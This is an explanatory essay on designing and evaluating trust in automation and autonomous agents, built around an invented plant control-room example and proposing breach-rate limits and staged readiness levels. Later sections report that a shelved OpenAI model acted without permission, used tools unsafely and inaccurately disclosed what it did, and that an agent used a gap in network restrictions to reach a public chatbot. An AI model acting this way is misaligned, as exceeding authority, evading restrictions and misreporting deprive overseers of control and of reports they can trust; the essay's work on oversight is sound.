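To find the cause of a fault, the aid and the operator each need information from the other. If the operator cannot enter the maintenance record, the aid may still display "blocked filter" the day after the crew replaced the filter. If the aid is to run the checks, the operator must be able to predict and direct what it does. Operators who give it low trust ratings may dislike losing control of a valve without notice, and a better explanation of its diagnoses would not solve that problem.

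Designers then repeat the analysis with the roles reversed. If the operator makes the diagnosis and the aid assists, she could enter "sticking valve" and see which readings count against it. Because she would form her own opinion before seeing the aid's output, she might be less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis without thinking.

The method could also have exposed a weakness on the bridge of the *Royal Majesty*, where neither the autopilot nor the officers could reliably detect that the receiver had begun to estimate the ship's position.

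Interdependence analysis does not measure the burden of meeting the needs it identifies. Every extra display takes some of the operator's attention, and a control room that met every need in the table could be harder to work in than the old one. Engineers can decide between features by comparing the operator's results with and without each one. The table's entries are also the designers' own judgments, and an aid that is usually reliable may not be when half its sensors are down for repair. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* extends the method to address this by adding each team member's competence and willingness and any outside factors that affect the task. The evidence for ITA so far comes from expert interviews and a focus group about search and rescue, so it is too early to say whether teams designed this way perform better.

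### Trusting as exploration

Even with a well-designed aid, the operator still has to find out where it works and where it fails. In the 2013 article *Trust in Automation*, Hoffman, Johnson, Bradshaw and Underbrink described trusting as a continuing process of active exploration. On this view, the operator keeps testing what the machine can do and revising how far she trusts it, because both the work and the machine change. Designers should make this testing easy and help her discover when advice that looks sound is not.

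In the control room, the operator might use a quiet shift to run the aid on recorded faults whose causes are known, or change one sensor reading and see whether the diagnosis changes. Suppose she learns in an hour that the aid misreads start-up faults. If she meets 20 of them a year, and following the aid wastes half an hour on each, that hour of testing saves her up to ten hours a year. Under the task-based definition, she has learned that support is negative for one kind of fault, which an average over all faults would have hidden.

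Exploration takes time away from other work, an update can make its results obsolete, and experimenting on a live reactor can be dangerous. Operators can also test only the situations they think of. Hoffman's account therefore supports encouraging operators to explore and giving them a simulator, but their exploration can't replace engineers' tests for rare failures.

### Responsive automation

Exploration is more useful when the machine can change in response to what people do. In 2021 Erin Chiou and John Lee argued that designers should make automation responsive, rather than maximise trust or only calibrate it. The National Academies quotes their definition of responsivity as the degree to which automation "effectively adapts to the person and situation". Lee had co-written the 2004 review that did much to make calibrated trust a design goal.

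They also argue that calibration is sometimes useless. If the operator and the aid both find leaks easily but struggle with failed sensors, knowing exactly when the aid will struggle does not help her, because she would do no better herself.

Operators can also be right to rely on a machine that does a job worse than they would. Suppose an operator can clear a fault in 10 minutes and the aid takes 15. The faulty line loses $100 a minute until someone clears the fault, and each minute the operator spends on the fault instead of watching the reactor costs an average of $150. Doing the job herself costs $2,500, and leaving it to the aid costs $1,500. An evaluator who compared only how fast each clears faults would tell her to stop using the aid. Judging the aid by how well it supports her task gives the right answer here if the evaluator counts the whole shift as the task.

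Chiou and John Lee analyse such cases with "situation structures", tables that set out the choices open to the person and the machine and the result of each combination. The tables distinguish coordination problems from cooperation problems. If the operator and the aid test the same valve at once, they spoil each other's results, but they can avoid this by agreeing who goes first. A cooperation problem arises if the plant's energy software is set to cut steam at six o'clock, when prices rise, but the operator needs steam to restart a line. Agreeing on an order doesn't help here, because one goal has to give way to the other. Responsive software might ask how long she needs, delay the cut and make up the saving overnight.

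The National Academies points out that most research on trust in automation assumes the operator and the machine share a goal, so it offers little guidance for cases where their goals conflict. The National Academies also notes that an operator may mistake a sound decision for an error when the AI acts on information she does not have. Better performance would not remove this reason for distrust.

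Responsivity is hard to measure. Chiou has since proposed five working criteria for it with Jessica Lee (a different Lee) in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. A responsive machine has the resources its task requires and gives timely warning when it does not. It anticipates the operator's needs and detects when the operator has missed a signal. It makes clear who is doing what, tracks changes in its surroundings and in its own abilities, and puts shared goals ahead of the operator's own when they conflict.

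The criteria began as a list of 15 issues drawn up by the project team. The team then searched for studies that supported or contradicted them, found 2,981 titles and selected 315 for full review. Chiou and Lee report substantial support and no gaps so far. This is weak evidence, because a search based on the list is unlikely to find issues missing from it, and the team had not yet tested the criteria on people using machines. Under the task-based definition, responsivity is best treated as a possible cause of support, and experiments are needed to test whether a more responsive aid improves the work.

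Responsivity can also conflict with predictability. An aid that adapts to each operator may behave differently after a change of shift, which would inconvenience an operator who takes over halfway through a fault. Designers could limit the problem by letting the aid adapt when and how it presents a diagnosis but not how it reaches one.

### Assurances aimed at behaviour

In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) want designers to influence what users do. They define an assurance as any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that can raise or lower a user's trust. An assurance can be part of how the agent works, such as a planning method simple enough to follow, or something that leaves its performance unchanged, such as a confidence figure on a display. It can adapt to the user and teach her over time, or be the same for everyone.

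They advise designers to judge assurances by "trust-related behaviours", which include assigning the agent a task, accepting its plan, asking for another plan, and switching it off to work by hand. They give this advice partly because designers can observe these behaviours but not trust itself. They also cite work by Dzindolet and others, in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise reported trust, but people's behaviour did not reflect their ratings.

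Designing for appropriate reliance is close to designing for support, and in many plants both would lead to the same display. They differ when relying on the aid appropriately takes the operator too much time or effort. Suppose a detailed explanation leads her to accept every correct diagnosis and reject every wrong one, but takes ten minutes to study. If she could have found the fault herself in eight minutes, she would be better off without the aid, even though she relies on it correctly.

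Assurances mainly go from the machine to the user. Interdependence analysis and responsive design give just as much weight to what the user can tell the machine and how far the user can change what it does. This input and control matter more as machines become more autonomous.

### What autonomy adds

Interdependence analysis begins with a list of the parts of the job, but designers cannot list them all for a machine that chooses its own actions. Suppose the plant replaces its aid with a software agent, and the operator tells it to bring a line back to normal pressure. The agent might test a valve, send the flow through a neighbouring unit, or silence an alarm that keeps interrupting its tests. The designers may not have anticipated all three actions, but they can still list the systems the agent can control, who else uses them, and which changes nobody can reverse.

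Israelsen and Ahmed treat autonomy as something the user delegates. The agent may do the task in its own way as long as it satisfies her "intent frame", which covers her goals, her plans, and any constraints or values she has stated. Knowing whether the agent can do the job within her constraints, and being told when it cannot, is more useful to her than seeing every calculation. If the agent showed her all of them, she would have to do much of the work she had delegated.

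Much of the agent's work happens out of the operator's sight. She may learn about an action only from its results or from the agent's own report, so she needs a record that the agent cannot alter.

Other people may feel the effects of the agent's actions before its operator does. If the agent diverts flow through the neighbouring unit, that unit's operator has to handle an unexpected load caused by a machine he did not choose. The National Academies cites research on people like him, whose work is interrupted by a technology they are not using, and on bystanders who get no benefit from it. The value of the first operator's task does not include these people's losses unless an evaluator adds them.

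### An agent that finishes the job without permission

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex tasks with less human help. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It could continue without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

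These press reports are based on OpenAI's own account and do not say how often any of this happened. Even so, the system they describe might score well on task support if an evaluator counted only finished tasks. The system's inaccurate reports would make the evaluator's mistake harder to discover.

In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the company has to balance keeping a model within scope against "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. These goals conflict because the same persistence that gets an agent past a failed test can also lead it to work around a missing permission. Agents can reduce this conflict by asking the operator how to proceed.

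Suppose the plant tries three agents on 100 faults each. At an obstacle, one agent stops, another asks the operator what to do, and the third continues. The operator spends three minutes answering each question. A finished job saves her half an hour, and an unfinished one saves nothing.

| | Stops | Asks | Pushes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished | 70 | 90 | 95 |
| Questions to the operator | 0 | 20 | 0 |
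| Jobs finished by exceeding authority | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Hours saved, ignoring authority | 35 | 44 | 47.5 |
| Hours saved if those 5 jobs count as unfinished | 35 | 44 | 45 |
| Hours saved if each of the 5 costs two hours | 35 | 44 | 37.5 |

Asking the operator recovers most of what the cautious agent loses and takes one hour of her time. Real questions may be more disruptive than that, since interrupting her during an emergency could do more harm than waiting.

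### Whether authority belongs inside the task

A defender of the task-based definition can argue that limits on authority were part of the task. On this view, the operator asked for normal pressure without disturbing the neighbouring unit, so an agent that disturbed it did a different task. Israelsen and Ahmed's intent frame supports this argument because it includes constraints as well as goals.

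Breaches are hard to score. In the table, the agent that pushes on still scores highest when its five breaches count as unfinished jobs, because it finishes as many of the other jobs as the agent that asks, without interrupting anyone. A two-hour penalty for each breach puts it behind the agent that asks but still ahead of the one that stops. With any finite penalty, enough good work elsewhere can offset a breach. An infinite penalty would prevent that, but any agent with the slightest chance of a breach would then have infinitely negative support, so no real machine could pass.

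An agent also needs permission to act, and the operator cannot always give it. She has no right to let an agent use the neighbouring unit, for example, even if that would help her, so her results cannot show whether the agent was allowed to use it. A good outcome does not authorise the act afterwards. An agent that opens a valve it was told to leave alone is still a problem for the plant, even if it happens to save the batch by doing so.

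For these reasons, authority is better treated as a separate condition. A plant could require both of the following before it lets an agent work unsupervised:

S > 0 and P(breach) ≤ r

S is task support, P(breach) is the probability that the agent exceeds its authority in one run, and r is the highest breach rate the plant will tolerate. The people a breach could harm should have a say in setting r, which should be lower for irreversible actions than for reversible ones. The task description should still include known limits, since the agent needs that information.

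This makes the task-based definition less simple, because support alone no longer decides whether the agent should be left to work. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, which several US space organisations wrote together, takes a similar view. It quotes a definition of trustworthiness as a system's real competency, given the authority it has and the consequences of what it might do. Under this definition, people first establish what authority a system has, then judge its competence in light of that authority.

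Rigid limits could be disastrous in an emergency if opening a forbidden valve is the only way to prevent an explosion. Plants already write emergency powers for people into their rules, and they can do the same for agents. It would be riskier to let the agent decide for itself when a larger goal justifies breaking a limit. Chiou and Lee say that a machine should put shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of the operator's when they conflict. This is sensible if someone has stated the shared goals and what the machine may do to pursue them, but an agent that has to infer them could treat almost any breach as serving the plant.

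Breaches of unwritten limits are harder to identify. Nobody told the agent not to silence the alarm, because no human operator would have needed to be told. An evaluator can count such a case as a breach if any competent colleague would have asked first, but that takes judgment, and two evaluators may disagree.

Demonstrating a low breach rate also takes a long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent exceeds its authority less than once in 1,000 runs, the plant would need about 3,000 runs without a breach. It cannot do all of these runs on live equipment, because it has no reason to trust the agent yet.

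### Trust in stages

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* offers a way to build up that evidence. Engineers have long rated the maturity of space technology from 1 to 9, and the paper uses two such scales, one for the autonomous system and one for people's trust in it. Comparing the two shows whether people are over-confident in an immature system or under-confident in a mature one.

The first scale runs from an idea with no code to a system that has flown successfully in several missions. At each level it covers how well tests have shown the system to work, how realistic its setting is, how complete the software is, and how well operators can work with it. The second scale mostly asks whether the system's performance is acceptable and understandable, and to whom. The plant examples here are invented:

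| Trust level | Who judges, and where | In the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The designer | The agent's planned behaviour makes sense |
| 3–4 | A tester, then the tester under varied conditions | Recorded faults, including some with failed sensors |
| 5 | An operator, in simulation | The training simulator |
| 6 | An operator, in a relevant environment | Live readings, but the agent only proposes actions |
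| 7 | An operator, in real operation | The agent runs reversible checks |
| 8 | An operator, under varied conditions that include known causes of error | Start-up, failed sensors and busy shifts |
| 9 | The whole community of operators, under varied conditions | Every crew |

Space engineers have several ways to give a system more autonomy without taking the full risk at each step. They can let the system make decisions without acting on them, so that operators can check those decisions first, as they did with AEGIS, which selects targets for scientific observation on Mars. Two spacecraft can practise a close approach by flying 50 km apart as if they were 1 km apart. Software on the Curiosity rover checks the vehicle's state eight times a second and stops a drive if, say, the rover tilts too far. A plant could copy all three methods with an agent that only proposes actions, a practice run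 on a simulated neighbouring unit, and a separate controller that stops the agent from operating forbidden valves.

The separate controller is especially useful for limits on authority, because it works whether or not the agent respects them. However, it can block only what its designers thought to forbid. PYMNTS reports that during training, an agent working on a search task used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions to query a public chatbot.

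The scales have some weaknesses as measures of trust. "Acceptable" has no fixed meaning, so two teams could give the same system different levels. On the first scale, the software requirement for level 7 is identical to the one for level 3. This is presumably a mistake, because the requirement describes early prototypes and level 6 already requires flight-standard code. Trust level 9 requires universal acceptance, so a single operator can prevent a system from reaching it, and a company might reach it by discouraging complaints. The trust scale also does not extend beyond the operators, although the same paper lists the surrounding community among those whose safety and property are at risk.

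Neither scale compares the work with and without the system. An agent could reach level 9 on both and still be slower than the crew it replaced. The plant could add that comparison, along with a count of breaches, starting at the simulator stage, and widen the agent's authority only when both results are good enough. Each new power would need its own evidence, since an agent ready to test a valve may not be ready to shut one.

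Updates are another reason to keep measuring. GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model OpenAI had already released, was more capable but, by OpenAI's account, worse at staying within its authority. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after holding back 6.1. A plant that had cleared the first Astra for reversible checks could run the same tests on the new version, but would need new results before giving it the same authority.
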